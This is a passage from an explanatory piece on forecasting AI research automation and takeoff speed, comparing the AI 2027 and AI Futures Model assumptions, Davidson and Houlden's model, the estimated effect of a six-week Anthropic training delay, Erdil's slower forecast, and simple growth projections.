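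They estimated when AI would automate coding partly by extending the trend in time horizons. In the superexponential version, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. Going from a one-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours then takes about 22 months, compared with 30 months at a constant doubling time.

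Critics objected that this rule largely determines the answer in advance. In this example, starting from a horizon of one second instead of one hour would delay the working-month horizon by only 13 months, compared with almost four years if the doubling time were constant. The forecast therefore depends less on how capable AI is today than on the assumed 10%, which is very hard to estimate from a short and noisy trend. METR criticised the project's later model for its sensitivity to a similar parameter.

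The project used a different method for the takeoff itself. According to Davidson and Houlden, it relied mainly on estimates of how long people would take to develop superhuman AI without AI's help, then adjusted for how much AI would speed up the work. For example, suppose people would need ten years to get from one milestone to the next. If AI makes research 5 times as fast at the start, and this speed-up rises exponentially with progress to 50 times at the end, the step takes about nine months. If people would need twenty years instead, it takes about a year and a half. The estimates of AI's speed-up were also very uncertain. The project estimated that research would be 5 times as fast with AI that could match the best coders, and 417 times as fast with AI that could match the best researchers.

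Davidson and Houlden calculated that their model gives roughly a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the project's median scenario. That scenario is therefore within their range, but towards the fast end.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%. At the 65% pace, the takeoff that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Without AI-assisted research, they expected it to be even later, because computation and research staff would grow more slowly.

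### The AI Futures Model and its November update

The project's later simulation, the AI Futures Model, also treats computation and human research staff as outside trends. In the model, AI first automates coding, then the judgment needed to choose and interpret experiments, and finally the whole research process. Each stage raises effective compute faster than the outside trends alone would, and the added effective compute makes AI better at the next stage.

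The model originally used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute automating coding would take. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would be.

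Their preferred method is based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. It extrapolates the extra speed rather than the total speed. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the extra is 0.5. If the extra then doubles every six months, engineers become 2, 3, 5 and then 9 times as fast as they would be without AI. The total is a constant plus an exponential, so its growth rate rises at first and then levels off. The method therefore assumes some acceleration in engineers' speed, but no singularity.

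In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier. METR's estimates at Anthropic imply that AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which *AI 2027* had forecast for five months later. All now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

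AI could be behind the scenario's schedule in one comparison and ahead in the other because the first covers many measurable predictions, while the second covers only how much AI speeds up research. The second comparison matters more for feedback, but it rests on rough estimates from one company.

The constant-pace projection also reaches a Superhuman AI Researcher by about the end of 2027, so feedback only partly explains the early date. Someone who thinks today's AI is much further from that milestone would predict a later date even with the same feedback.

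### The effect of a six-week training delay

The project has also modelled the effect of a real delay. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls this a very substantial delay, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

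Amodei and Lifland measure different things. Six weeks can be a large part of one company's lead over its rivals and still have little effect on when some company reaches a dangerous level of capability.

The estimate also suggests that one training run is a small part of the process. If all AI progress stopped for six weeks and then continued as before, every later milestone would arrive six weeks late, however strong the feedback. We would expect a delay of 2 to 3 days if progress towards dangerous capabilities slowed by only 5% to 7% during those weeks. Such a small slowdown is plausible because smaller-scale research continues, the company can use its chips for other work, and its competitors aren't delaying. When the large training run starts, it can also use any better algorithms that researchers have found in the meantime.

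A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. That could have a larger effect than the pause, because it removes labour from the research loop as long as they stay in their new jobs.

### Erdil's slower forecast

The economist and AI researcher Ege Erdil expects automation to take much longer than the AI Futures Project does. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, 13 years after the project's forecast for automating AI research. Part of this gap arises because full automation is a more demanding milestone.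 But the forecasts also differ on similar milestones, and the project gives a 35% to 65% chance of AI that outperforms top experts even before 2028.

According to Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and Matthew Barnett had already doubted in 2025 that a software intelligence explosion would raise algorithmic efficiency more than tenfold. If efficiency normally triples each year, a tenfold gain equals about two years of ordinary progress. Davidson and Houlden expect gains of at least several factors of ten.

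The explosion could plausibly end early if research labour can't easily replace computation for experiments. AI researchers would quickly make the improvements that need few experiments, and then further progress would have to wait for more chips. Davidson and Houlden's model has no such hard limit, because it sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and computation at 1.

### Comparison with simpler projections

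The next table compares Davidson and Houlden's central case with simpler projections. All of them start when AI takes over AI research. As before, one year of progress means the amount of progress made in a year at recent rates.

| Path | Time for 3 years of progress | Time for 10 years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at the recent rate | 36 months | 120 months |
| Constant at twice the recent rate | 18 months | 60 months |
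| Double-exponential, growth rate doubling every 57 years | 35 months | 113 months |
| Double-exponential, growth rate doubling every year | 19 months | 36 months |
| Eightfold jump in software progress, then constant | 9 months | 30 months |
| Davidson and Houlden's central case | About 7.5 months | Not within a century |

The two double exponentials have the same form, but the one that matches Kurzweil's curve for computing is almost indistinguishable from a constant trend, while the other is more than three times as fast over ten years' worth of progress. We therefore learn very little about a takeoff's speed from knowing that it is double-exponential, unless we also know how quickly the growth rate rises. The main feedback loops in the simulations here produce hyperbolic growth while returns stay above the threshold, and slower growth once returns fall or a bottleneck takes over, but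 none produces a double exponential.

The central case starts as the fastest path but ends as the slowest, because progress slows near the ceiling. A constant trend at the recent rate would overtake it after about seven years. Continued growth in computation would change this. If chips kept adding half a year of progress every year, they would hardly affect the first few months but would provide most of the progress after the software gains faded.

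Which assumptions matter most therefore depends on how far ahead we look. In the first year after full automation, the size of the initial jump matters most. A 2-fold jump with no further acceleration gives one year's worth of AI progress from software, while a 32-fold jump gives 16 years' worth if the ceiling is far enough away. Over several years, the results depend more on whether AI labour can make up for a shortage of chips, how quickly r falls, and whether chip production and the wider economy become part of the feedback loop. Forecasts of when this period will begin depend on how close today's AI is to automating research, which none of the equations can determine.
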